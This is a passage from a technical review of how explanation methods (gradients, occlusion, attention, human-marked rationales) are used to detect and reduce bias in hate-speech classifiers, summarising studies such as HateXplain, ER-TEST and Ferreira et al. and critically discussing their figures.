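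A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness, but that may be enough for a developer who only needs to know which predictions to check first. When the researchers split Qwen3 4B's predictions in half by gradient length, average unfairness was 5.02 in the half with longer gradients and 0.09 in the other, so about 98% of the total was in the first half. Some of this may reflect how close each decision was. When a detector is almost certain, gradients are often small and swapping one word rarely changes much, whatever the word is. Ranking the predictions by the detector's uncertainty would be a useful comparison.

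Occlusion's success is also less impressive than it looks, because occlusion changes the group's name and measures the effect on the output, which is nearly the definition of individual unfairness. A developer with a list of group names could swap them and measure the unfairness directly, with one extra run for each alternative group. On Qwen3 4B, occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment and gradients took 0.24. Explanations are more useful where a swap would produce nonsense or the list is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues scored only five pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender, the correlations hardly changed.

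Surprisingly, faithfulness, shown in the last column of the table, did not predict which methods would be useful. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the layers of the network, was the most faithful method on BERT by this measure but only average at finding unfair predictions. Occlusion with the sign ignored was the best at finding them but almost the least faithful. Wang and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all the words, while their test uses only the score of the group's name, and that masking a word differs from replacing it with another group's name.

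The missing sign probably matters too. A word that counts against the label gets a high score once its sign is gone, and masking it raises the label's probability, which lowers comprehensiveness. So the result means that a general faithfulness score is a poor guide to choosing a method for a specific job, and a test on that job is better. It does not mean that a developer can trust explanations that misrepresent the classifier.

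### Asking the model or asking people

Researchers can also ask a language model what influenced its answer, which would be simpler than calculating gradients. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 4B on the 4,000 race comments. In one version, they asked the model whether stereotypes or biases had influenced its previous answer. In the other, they asked it for the five or ten words that had influenced the answer most, and counted the prediction as biased if a group's name was among them.

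| Way of flagging | Flagged / not flagged | Average unfairness, flagged / not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked whether it was biased | 86 / 3,914 | 0.065 / 2.59 |
| Model picks five words | 2,063 / 1,904 | 3.55 / 1.49 |
| Model picks ten words | 2,176 / 1,474 | 2.93 / 1.56 |
| Half with the highest gradient length | 2,000 / 2,000 | 5.02 / 0.09 |

When asked directly, the model reported bias in only 2% of cases. Those 86 predictions were far less unfair than the rest, and all were for comments the model had classified as toxic. Its choice of words was somewhat informative but separated the predictions much less clearly than gradient length did. These results come from one small model judging itself, and a larger model or a separate judge might do better.

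A separate judge can make the opposite mistake. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos and informal spelling to texts that four language models judged for bias. Taken together, the models changed their verdicts from neutral to "biased" significantly more often than the reverse, and the same held for three of them individually. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that models tuned as safety filters recognised hateful content accurately but spotted stereotypes poorly. In both studies the models judged the content of a text, which is easier to observe than the reasons for a prediction.

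People did somewhat better when they could see explanations. Six annotators read 48 comments about race, with explanations of predictions from BERT or Qwen3 4B. They rated from 1 to 5 how easy each explanation was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their bias ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 for occlusion without signs, 0.40 for attention and 0.34 for ordinary occlusion. The correlation was only 0.12 for the length version of gradient times input, although the annotators found it the easiest to interpret (3.2 on average). They found attention the hardest (2.3). Four of the six said that explanations without signs helped them more. With so few comments, the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. But the method people found clearest helped them less than the others, which is a good reason not to choose a method by asking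 users which one they like.

### Choosing the fairest detector

If high scores on group names mark unfair predictions, the detector with the lowest average score may be the fairest. Wang and colleagues tested this on seven versions of each trained network and four of each language model. They ranked the versions by their average score on group names in a validation set (texts set aside for choosing between versions), using 500 comments for race, 500 for gender and 200 for religion. They then compared this ranking with individual unfairness on the test set. As a baseline, they also ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the same validation comments.

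No explanation method consistently matched the baseline, which ranked all four versions perfectly for the language models. Gradient length ranked the BERT versions well for race and religion, and occlusion ranked the Qwen3 4B versions well for gender and religion, but neither was dependable elsewhere. The explanations were even worse at identifying the single fairest version, averaging below a random ranking. They also often take more computation than the baseline, so there is no practical reason to use them to compare the versions' fairness.

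Wang and colleagues suggest that the first use works and the second fails because a repair changes the explanations as well as the behaviour. In an invented example, detector A gives the group's name scores of 0.8 and 0.2 in two comments, and its predictions have unfairness of 30 and 5. Detector B gives the name scores of 0.3 and 0.1, and its predictions have unfairness of 40 and 10. Within each detector, the higher score marks the less fair prediction. But the two detectors' scores are on different scales, so someone who chose the detector with the lower average score would choose B, which is less fair.

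Other research makes this explanation plausible. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods can favour certain words or positions regardless of the content. These preferences depend on the method, the type of model and the random seed used in training. On a newer relative of BERT, for instance, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text. Two detectors could therefore give a group's name different scores for reasons unrelated to fairness.

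Choosing a detector by group disparity was even harder, because neither the explanations nor the disparities measured on the validation set predicted how the detectors ranked on test disparity better than chance. A few hundred comments are evidently too few to tell which detector has the smaller gap in error rates, so a developer who cares about those gaps needs a larger validation set before turning to explanations.

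### Penalties during training

For the third use, Wang and colleagues penalised the group names' scores during training, as Kennedy and colleagues had. They tried penalty strengths (α) of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and chose between the resulting detectors on the validation set using the harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness:

balance = 2 × accuracy × (100 − unfairness) ÷ (accuracy + 100 − unfairness)

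With accuracy near 78 and fairness near 97, losing a point of accuracy lowers the score about one and a half times as much as gaining a point of fairness raises it. The researchers repeated the choice for each measure of unfairness, so the best results on different measures may come from different detectors.

Across networks and datasets, the penalties reduced false-negative disparity most consistently. Attention-based penalties and the length version of gradient times input gave the best overall balance. Occlusion reduced bias most on RoBERTa but often lowered accuracy more. The exact figures for a penalty on integrated gradients in BERT, measured for race on Civil Comments, show how uneven the gains can be. Without the penalty, BERT's accuracy there was 78.97%.

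| Measure used to choose α | Without penalty | With penalty | Accuracy with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy disparity | 1.63 | 3.34 | 78.55 |
| False-positive disparity | 1.04 | 3.34 | 78.55 |
| False-negative disparity | 8.85 | 2.14 | 77.98 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 78.37 |

The penalty cut false-negative disparity by about three quarters and lowered accuracy by one point. That is a substantial gain if the detector now catches abuse of both groups equally well. But the disparity would also shrink if the detector got worse at catching abuse of the group it used to protect better, and the figure doesn't show which happened. The other two disparities rose, even though the researchers had chosen α to keep them low. Both were small to begin with, and validation disparities had already predicted test disparities poorly.

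In a preliminary comparison for race, the simpler repair of training on swapped copies brought individual unfairness to 0.55, while a penalty on gradient times input (the L1 version, which adds up absolute values) brought it to 1.47. Combining the two brought it to 0.001. Wang and colleagues list no accuracy for these detectors, and a detector that gave every comment the same probability would get a perfect score of zero, so the combination needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

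Penalising only the five pronouns instead of the full list of gender words reduced bias slightly less but preserved accuracy better. This is more encouraging than the result from Attanasio and colleagues, whose penalty stopped helping when they removed "woman" and "women" from the list. The two studies used different data and penalties, so a developer should still check the groups that a list leaves out.

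Lower unfairness in these tests is not evidence that a detector resists deliberate evasion, because the only edits tested were swaps of group names. If someone replaces a letter of an insult with a digit, the detector may miss the comment whichever group it names, and its individual unfairness would be zero. A penalty could make evasion easier by shifting the detector's reliance from group names to a few insults that are easy to misspell. Wang and colleagues caution that their findings could be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

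### Why an earlier study reached the opposite conclusion

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, used a very similar penalty to show that explanations can hide unfairness. They worked with tables of personal data, such as census and credit records, and small neural networks. After training a network normally, they trained it further with a penalty on the gradient for one sensitive feature, such as gender:

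new loss = label loss + (α ÷ n) × sum over the n people of | gradient of the label loss with respect to the feature |

Six explanation methods then rated the feature as unimportant, including LIME and SHAP, which the penalty had not targeted. On the census data, the number of people for whom SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features fell from about 3,800 to almost zero. Test accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and feature. Fairness changed unpredictably, improving for some features and worsening for others.

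This can happen in two ways. A network may ignore gender but infer much the same information from other features, such as whether someone is listed as a husband or a wife. Or it may still use gender in a way that the gradient doesn't show. For example, the function 3x² − 2x³ has a slope of zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, yet it rises from 0 to 1 between them. If 0 stands for men and 1 for women, a gradient penalty would be zero for both groups. Dimanov and colleagues favour the second explanation because their networks were more accurate than networks that had the feature held constant. Swapping the feature's value and comparing the outputs would reveal this reliance.

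Wang and colleagues attribute their better results mainly to tuning. Dimanov and colleagues used a penalty strength of α = 3 throughout, chosen to give the feature low attribution scores while changing few predictions. There is no particular reason to expect a penalty chosen this way to make the network fairer. Tuning on fairness lets a developer reject any strength that lowers the scores without reducing the bias. It also requires a validation set on which the developer can measure fairness directly, so they don't have to rely on low attribution scores as proof of fairness.

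The two studies also mostly measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Dimanov and colleagues give an example with five loan applicants and a model that ignores age. The model approves both older applicants who deserve a loan and rejects the only young one who does. Changing anyone's age would not change the decisions, so individual unfairness is zero, but the approval rate for deserving applicants is 100% among the older ones and 0% among the young. Wang and colleagues report their best bias-detection results for individual unfairness, and their explanations predicted group disparities no better than chance.

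They also checked whether their penalties had merely hidden the bias. In BERT detectors trained with penalties for race, occlusion and most of the length-based scores still tracked individual unfairness about as well as before. Attention became much less informative, especially in detectors trained with a penalty on attention, and integrated gradients got worse after gradient-based penalties. A developer who repairs a detector by penalising one kind of explanation should check the result with another kind and with swapped texts.

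## Training classifiers on the words people mark as reasons

Penalties on group names discourage a detector from relying on those names, but they don't give it better words to rely on. To do that, developers can have annotators mark the words that justify each label, then train the network to give those words high attribution scores. They hope that a classifier that uses the same evidence as people will also work on texts from new sources. Early tests supported this, but later ones showed that a network can learn to give the marked words high scores while still relying on much the same words as before.

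### How HateXplain collected and used rationales

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, found by searching for words from lists used in earlier hate-speech research. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and chose the groups it targeted. The majority decided the label, and the researchers set aside 919 posts on which all three workers disagreed. Agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For each hateful or offensive post, two or three workers then highlighted the words that justified the label. They marked between five and six tokens per post on average, while the average post in the dataset has 23.

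To train a network on these marks, the researchers turned them into target attention weights:

target for token i = exp(mᵢ / τ) ÷ sum over tokens j of: exp(mⱼ / τ)

where mᵢ is the share of workers who marked token i, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the target favours the marked tokens. Suppose that a post has four tokens, that all three workers mark the second and that two of them mark the third. With τ = 1 the targets are 0.15, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.15, which hardly separates the marked tokens from the rest. With τ = 0.2 they are about 0.01, 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01. Normal posts have no marks, so every token in them gets the same target.

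Mathew and colleagues added a second loss term that compares these targets with the attention weights in BERT's last layer. They made this term count 100 times as much as the label loss. They did the same with a recurrent network that has an attention layer. Each cell in the table gives the result with labels only, then with rationales.

| Measure | BERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 → 0.698 | 0.621 → 0.629 |
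| AUC, toxic and normal posts about the same group | 0.762 → 0.807 | 0.653 → 0.691 |
| AUC, normal posts about a group and toxic posts about others | 0.709 → 0.745 | 0.662 → 0.636 |
| AUC, toxic posts about a group and normal posts about others | 0.757 → 0.763 | 0.668 → 0.674 |
| Attention's agreement with annotators | 0.778 → 0.626 | 0.643 → 0.841 |
| LIME's agreement with annotators | 0.747 → 0.722 | 0.650 → 0.685 |

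The AUC rows combine results for ten groups, giving most weight to the groups with the worst results. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the marked words have the highest attribution scores.

The accuracy gain of 0.8 percentage points is about 15 of the roughly 1,900 test posts. It could easily be chance, since Mathew and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies over repeated runs. The bias results for BERT are more promising. The recurrent network got worse on the bias measure that reflects false positives (the third row), although Mathew and colleagues describe the improvement as covering all the bias measures.

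The even targets for normal posts may explain some of the improvement. They discourage the network from concentrating on a single word in a normal post. The entropy method of Attanasio and colleagues has a similar effect without using rationales. A version trained with even targets for normal posts and no targets for the others would show how much the marked words contribute.

The agreement scores are harder to understand, because BERT's attention agreed with the annotators less after the training even though the second loss term rewards agreement. Mathew and colleagues note the fall but do not explain it. The better BERT classifier therefore had explanations that looked worse to people, an early sign that improving a classifier does not always improve its explanations.

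### Choosing a distance and an attribution method

HateXplain's training is a form of explanation regularisation, with this general loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance between the attribution scores and the rationale

The rationale here is a list of ones and zeros showing which words people marked. Developers have to choose an attribution method, a distance and a value for λ. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared six distances and three attribution methods: gradient times input, last-layer attention and UNIREX, which trains a model to produce the word scores.

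The distances differ mainly in how strict they are. Suppose that a five-word review has two marked words with scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three unmarked words with scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean absolute error compares each score with 1 or 0 and averages the gaps, which gives (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.36. The order loss only requires every marked word to outrank every unmarked one:

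order loss = sum over marked words of: (min(score ÷ highest unmarked score − 1, 0))²

The marked word with 0.6 ranks above the highest unmarked word, which has 0.5, so it adds nothing to the order loss. The marked word with 0.3 adds (0.3 ÷ 0.5 − 1)² = 0.16. If the unmarked 0.5 fell to 0.2, the order loss would be zero, but the mean absolute error would still be 0.30.

### Three tests on unfamiliar text

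Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird, a transformer, on the film-review sentences in SST. The rationales for these sentences come from people's ratings of how positive or negative individual phrases are, not from people marking reasons directly.

The first test used reviews from other sources: Amazon products, Yelp restaurants and a set of long film reviews called Movies. The second used contrast sets, in which people edit real reviews to change their meaning. A classifier gets credit only if it labels a review and all its edited versions correctly. The third used functional tests, texts built from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling typos or negation.

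The first four columns of the table show accuracy, and the last shows the share of contrast sets classified fully correctly. Values are percentages, given as averages and standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 73.9 ± 4.6 |
| Gradient times input, absolute error | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 81.5 ± 1.9 |
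| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 81.3 ± 0.6 |
| Gradient times input, order loss | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 89.5 ± 2.7 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 69.7 ± 11.5 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 86.4 ± 3.6 | 83.6 ± 6.4 | 74.7 ± 14.5 | 29.3 ± 33.1 |

Accuracy on the familiar data, SST, stayed near 94% in every version, so testing on SST alone would not have distinguished a version that scored 96% on Movies from one that scored 75%. Gradient times input raised accuracy on Movies by 5.7 points when used with the absolute error, but lowered it by 5.3 points when used with the order loss.

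No distance was best on every test. The order loss did badly on reviews but had the lowest average failure rate in the functional tests. Joshi and colleagues also trained networks for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On an unfamiliar dataset, the order loss again did best, raising the F1 score from 46.2 to 55.3. A developer would need some out-of-domain data to know which distance to choose.

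Marking words in every training text takes a lot of work, so Joshi and colleagues also tried sources that need less work. A ready-made list of about 170,000 positive and negative words and phrases worked as well as individual marks on Movies (95.8% with gradient times input and the absolute error), but usually did worse in the functional tests. Crowd workers took an average of 110 seconds per review to mark the reasons for a known label, and 141 seconds to label a new review. When the classifier started with 1,000 labelled reviews, 30 minutes of marking helped about as much on average as 24 hours of labelling.

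That last result is hard to believe. Thirty minutes is enough time to mark words in 16 reviews, while 24 hours is enough to label 615 new ones, and it isn't clear how a network could learn from 16 marked reviews which words matter in general. Marking more reviews did not reliably improve accuracy. When a random 15% of the training reviews had marks, accuracy on Movies was 86.2%, lower than with no marks.

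Random variation between runs is a likely reason. The labels-only average on Movies was 89.8% with a standard deviation of 6.8, about what two runs at 94% and one at 82% would produce. With only three runs, a method can appear to add several points just by avoiding one bad run.

### The same losses in hate-speech detection

In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues applied gradient times input to hate speech classification. They had no marked words for individual posts, so they used a list of group identifiers as the words that should not matter. They trained on Stormfront and tested on two other collections, tweets from HatEval and posts from Gab. To compute disparity, they took the gap, for each listed word, between the false-positive rate for posts with that word and the overall rate, then added up the gaps.

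| Training | Disparity, Stormfront | Disparity, HatEval | Disparity, Gab | Accuracy on Gab (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 | 89.4 |
| Squared error | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 | 88.2 |
| Absolute error | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 | 88.1 |
| Order loss | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 92.8 |

Only the order loss reduced the disparity. The absolute error, which had worked well on reviews, increased it on all three collections. This is probably because the researchers' rationales marked the group identifiers as unimportant and every other word as important. The absolute and squared errors therefore push the scores of words like "the" and "for" towards 1, which no sensible classifier can satisfy. The order loss only requires the other words to score higher than the group identifiers, which is closer to what a developer wants. Kennedy and colleagues avoided the problem by penalising only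 the listed words.

### Does the training change what a classifier relies on?

The usual explanation for the gains on unfamiliar reviews is that the classifier learns to rely more on the marked words. Researchers had mostly checked this with the same attribution method they used in training. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) checked it with other methods. They used BigBird, SST and the absolute error, as Joshi and colleagues had, but trained each version 15 times.

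They trained on three kinds of attribution score: top-layer attention, which covers only the last layer; attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers; and gradient times input, which also depends on the whole network. They then measured agreement with the rationales by an AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 means that every marked word outranks every unmarked one. They used some other methods only for checking, including DecompX, which Wang and colleagues had also tested.

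The table gives F1 scores and agreement. The "forced" versions are a second experiment, described below.

| Training | F1, SST | F1, Movies | F1, Yelp | Agreement by the trained method | Agreement by DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | – | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.4 |
| Attention rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 27.9 → 28.7 | 58.6 |
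| Gradient times input | 94.1 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 50.7 → 53.8 | 58.0 |
| Top-layer attention, forced | 94.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 |
| Attention rollout, forced | 91.1 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 |
| Gradient times input, forced | 91.6 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 50.7 → 81.5 | 61.3 |

Training on top-layer attention raised agreement from 35.6 to 78.6 when the researchers measured it with top-layer attention. Agreement did not change when they measured it with DecompX, and it hardly changed with gradient times input or attention rollout. It rose from 59.0 to 64.5 with ALTI, so there may have been a small real change, but this was much smaller than the 43-point rise measured with top-layer attention.

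The benefit on unfamiliar reviews also shrank. Gradient times input with the absolute error added 5.7 points on Movies in the three runs by Joshi and colleagues, but only 0.1 in the 15 runs by Ferreira and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, because one study reports accuracy and the other F1, and Joshi and colleagues fixed λ at 1 while Ferreira and colleagues chose settings by classification performance. Top-layer attention did better, adding 2.1 points on Movies and 0.7 on Yelp. Based on the spreads in the table, these gains are about 1.6 and 2.4 times their standard errors, so only the gain on Yelp is reasonably secure.

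### How a network can satisfy the penalty

Each layer of a transformer mixes information between words, so by the last layer the numbers stored at the position of "lovely" may contain a good deal about the other words in the review. Top-layer attention weights show which positions the network uses in that last layer, and these can differ from the words its prediction depends on.

Take an invented two-layer network and a review with two words, "lovely", which people marked, and "Spielberg", which they did not. Their embeddings are x₁ and x₂. The first layer adds the second word's information to the first position, and the last layer puts all its attention on that position:

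after the first layer: h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂

output = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂ = x₁ + x₂

The attention weights are 1 for "lovely" and 0 for "Spielberg", which matches the rationale, so the penalty is zero. But the output depends equally on both words. DecompX would split the credit between them because it follows x₂ through the first layer.

Ferreira and colleagues found this pattern in their classifiers. They measured agreement layer by layer and found that training on top-layer attention had changed only the top layer. Pruthi and colleagues had deliberately trained networks so that the attention weights would not reveal their reliance on forbidden words, whereas Ferreira and colleagues got their result while trying to make a classifier more transparent.

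Attention rollout and gradient times input are harder to satisfy this way because they depend on all the layers. But ordinary training barely raised agreement even on those two measures. As the researchers increased λ, the explanation loss fell and the label loss rose, more steeply for rollout than for top-layer attention. Since they chose settings by how well the network classified, they ended up with versions on which the penalty had little effect.

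### What happened when the researchers forced the change

To see what real reliance on the marked words would do, Ferreira and colleagues turned the penalty into a limit:

minimise the label loss, subject to: explanation loss ≤ b

They set the limit b close to the lowest explanation loss a network could reach when trained on that loss alone. With rollout, agreement measured by DecompX rose from 58.5 to 76.9, and it also rose under every other attribution method. But F1 fell by about three points on SST and by one to two and a half points on each unfamiliar dataset. Gradient times input did worse, with a 15-point drop on Movies and huge differences between runs. With top-layer attention, even this strict limit left agreement by DecompX unchanged, and the gain on unfamiliar reviews disappeared.

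The classifiers that relied most on the marked words were therefore the least accurate, possibly because unmarked words often carry evidence too. Words like "but" and "supposedly" can change the meaning of a review even if nobody would call them positive or negative. The limit was also extreme, and a milder increase in reliance might not reduce accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues suggest looking for a better balance, for example by letting the network learn which layers to regularise. They tested one pre-trained network on one task, so the results could differ for hate speech.

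The study gives another explanation for the better averages on unfamiliar reviews. Without rationales, a few of the 15 runs did very badly on Movies and pulled the average down. With top-layer attention, fewer runs did so, and the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4. A penalty can plausibly steady training this way without making the network rely on better evidence, though the study does not establish how.

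Fewer bad runs would still help a developer who trains only one classifier, particularly because bad runs are hard to recognise. F1 on SST didn't predict which runs would do well on unfamiliar reviews, and neither did agreement with the rationales, even when measured on those reviews. A developer could instead train several versions and compare them on a few hundred labelled texts from the new source, which requires no rationales.

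### Does it matter which words people mark?

If the benefit came only from steadier training, wrong reasons should work as well as right ones. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this with written explanations in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, giving a label and then a sentence explaining it. As a control, they shuffled the explanations so that each pair of sentences came with an explanation written for a different pair.

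The table shows results for BART-large, a model that both reads and generates text, trained on 1,000 pairs. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Accuracy, labels only (%) | Change with real explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pairs | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Pairs that people edited to change the label | 71.2 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
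| Pairs in which surface clues suggest the wrong label | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| HANS, a test of reliance on shared words and sentence structure | 50.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Real explanations helped and shuffled ones did harm, except on HANS, where all versions scored about 50%. So the content of the explanations mattered, at least for this model, and three others showed a similar trend. The kind of explanation also mattered. In a test with everyday questions, explanations of why the right answer is right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 4.1. The second kind is longer, but shortening it did not help.

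But the benefit depended on having little training data. With more data, the explanations often made the models rely more on surface clues. The results also don't transfer directly to training on marked words. A model that has to write an explanation must represent its content somewhere, whereas a network can satisfy a penalty on top-layer attention by moving information around in the layers below. An equivalent control for HateXplain would be to move the marks to random words in the same post and check whether the bias results still improve.

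Even genuine marks vary in value. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) observes that earlier attempts to train on rationales had generally raised accuracy little, and investigates why. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, BERT answered 68% correctly from the full text and 74% when it saw only the sentences people had marked. Dropping about 40% of the marked tokens at random removed this advantage, while adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. About a quarter of the rationales led BERT to a wrong answer when it saw nothing else, and it answered 27% of those questions correctly from the full text.

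Carton and colleagues therefore changed the training to penalise missing a marked word more than including an unmarked one, and to skip unhelpful rationales. This raised accuracy by 0.4% to 3% on three datasets. They also warn that marks can accidentally reveal the label. This probably happened in one dataset, where annotators had different marking instructions for each label. A network trained on both the full texts and the marked words reached almost 100% accuracy there when given only the marked words. HateXplain has a milder version of this problem, since a post gets uneven attention targets only if people labelled it hateful or offensive. Some of the benefit of training on these targets could come from the fact that they partly repeat the label.

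### Predicting when rationales will help

A developer would like to know in advance whether a set of rationales is worth using. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, by Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), tests the obvious candidate, a measure called sufficiency:

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(marked words alone)

where f is the probability of a given label. (Balkır and colleagues used the same word for something else, how often a label survives when the other words change.) A value near zero means that the marked words are enough for the prediction, so one would expect training on them to help most.

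The researchers used 14 classification tasks, including HateXplain, film reviews and finding arguments in text. They trained four small transformers on each task with and without a loss on last-layer attention, three times each.

| Network | Tasks where the average improved, out of 14 | Tasks where the improvement was consistent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 |
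| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 |

The average improved in 27 of the 56 combinations, about what one would expect if the rationales had no effect. (The study gives the last column as percentages of the improved tasks, and three runs are too few to judge consistency firmly.) But BERT's results look better than chance. Its largest gain was in finding arguments on topics missing from the training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Supporters of the method expect this kind of out-of-domain gain, but ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo did not show it.

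Sufficiency did not predict which tasks would benefit. Within tasks, the classifiers were often more accurate on the texts where the marked words were least sufficient. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mostly reflects how the remaining words affect the prediction, and that it is a poor guide to whether the marked words are worth learning from.

When combining annotators' marks for HateXplain, they generally got better results by using every word that at least one person had marked than by using only the words that everyone had marked. This fits with the finding by Carton and colleagues that missing words do more harm than extra ones. With only the unanimously marked words, HateXplain was BERT's worst task of the 14.

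### Training on stated stereotypes

Marked words are of limited use for posts that imply something hateful without using a hateful word. In *Incorporating Human Explanations for Robust Hate Speech Detection*, Chen, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) instead used short sentences in which annotators had written down the stereotype behind a post. They trained RoBERTa on pairs of posts and sentences to judge whether the post expresses the stereotype, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. They made the contradictions by replacing a word in the stereotype with its opposite.

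Unlike most studies of human reasons, this one edited the test texts, either removing the word with the highest gradient-times-input score or inserting words that should make no difference. The researchers also tested an ordinary RoBERTa hate-speech detector in the same way. Its accuracy was 80.9% before the edits.

| Edit | Accuracy lost, hate-speech detector (points) | Accuracy lost, stereotype model (points) |
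|---|---|---|
| Remove the highest-scoring word | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Insert common words | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| Insert rare or misspelled words | 38.4 | 11.3 |
| Put a question word at the start | 19.2 | 2.6 |

The ordinary detector is very fragile. Putting "why" or "what" in front of a post lowers its score by 19 points. Many hateful jokes in the data are questions, so it had probably learned to associate question words with hate speech. But the comparison does not show that stereotypes made hate-speech detection more robust, because the two networks perform different tasks. The stereotype model reads a second sentence that the edits leave unchanged, and it chooses between three labels. It also needs someone to supply a stereotype, so it can't replace the detector as it stands. A fair test would train it further to detect hate speech and then apply the same edits. Some of the inserted words, such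 as "issnowflake", also aren't obviously harmless.

### Agreement and robustness in the 2026 studies

Studies from 2026 of rationale training for hate speech detection have mostly measured whether explanations match the annotators' marks. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on HateXplain and on BullySent, a collection of about 6,500 posts in a mixture of Hindi and English. They applied the penalty only to harmful posts and tried four attribution methods.

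| Attribution method in training | F1, HateXplain | F1, BullySent | Agreement with annotators, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.83 | not given |
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Attention | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The agreement column gives the F1 score for the overlap between the highest-scoring words and the marked ones. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the training improves agreement, but they give no agreement score for the detector without a penalty, so the other scores have no baseline. Classification improves by at most two hundredths, and the results table does not report the spread between runs. The researchers also chose the best of nine values of λ for each method by its validation score, which gives the penalised detectors more chances to score well than the ordinary one.

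As in the work on film reviews, the table shows that training with LIME on HateXplain gave the same F1 as training with attention, although LIME's explanations agreed with the annotators far less. Each detector's agreement score was computed with the explanation method used to train it, so even the 0.58 for attention may be weak evidence of what that detector relies on. Scoring all the detectors with DecompX, or with any method that none of them was trained with, would be more informative.

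Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, examined whether explanations agree with annotators equally well for posts about different groups. Their network has one output for the label and another that predicts which words people marked. A third part predicts the targeted group from the network's internal representation, and training changes the representation to make that prediction harder. They used integrated gradients and SHAP to produce the explanations, and measured the largest difference in average agreement between any two groups.

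The combined method reduced this gap, and its accuracy was 8.9 points higher than BERT's. It builds on RoBERTa, so some of the gain may come from the stronger starting network. Increasing the pressure to hide the group narrowed the gap further but lowered F1 somewhat. Equal agreement across groups could help moderators who read the explanations, because the highlights would be equally sensible whichever group a post is about. It doesn't mean that the detector makes equally many mistakes about each group, or show how well it handles misspelled insults.

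*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) comes closer to testing behaviour. It uses a squared distance between attribution scores and marks, and sets out to compare false-positive and false-negative rates for posts about each group in HateXplain. It also examines how performance changes with the amount of language mixing in BullySent. Both comparisons could reveal a detector that works well on average but fails on particular kinds of post. The preprint reports better agreement with annotators and "competitive" classification, and states that the method is not offered as a fairness repair.

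The preprint treats BullySent as a collection without rationales, so it serves as a test of whether training on HateXplain's marks carries over to a new setting. Qureshi and colleagues, however, describe BullySent as having marks on individual words. This affects comparisons of the two studies, because a gain on BullySent would be evidence of transfer under the first description but an ordinary in-domain result under the second.

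## Turning the words behind errors into new training examples

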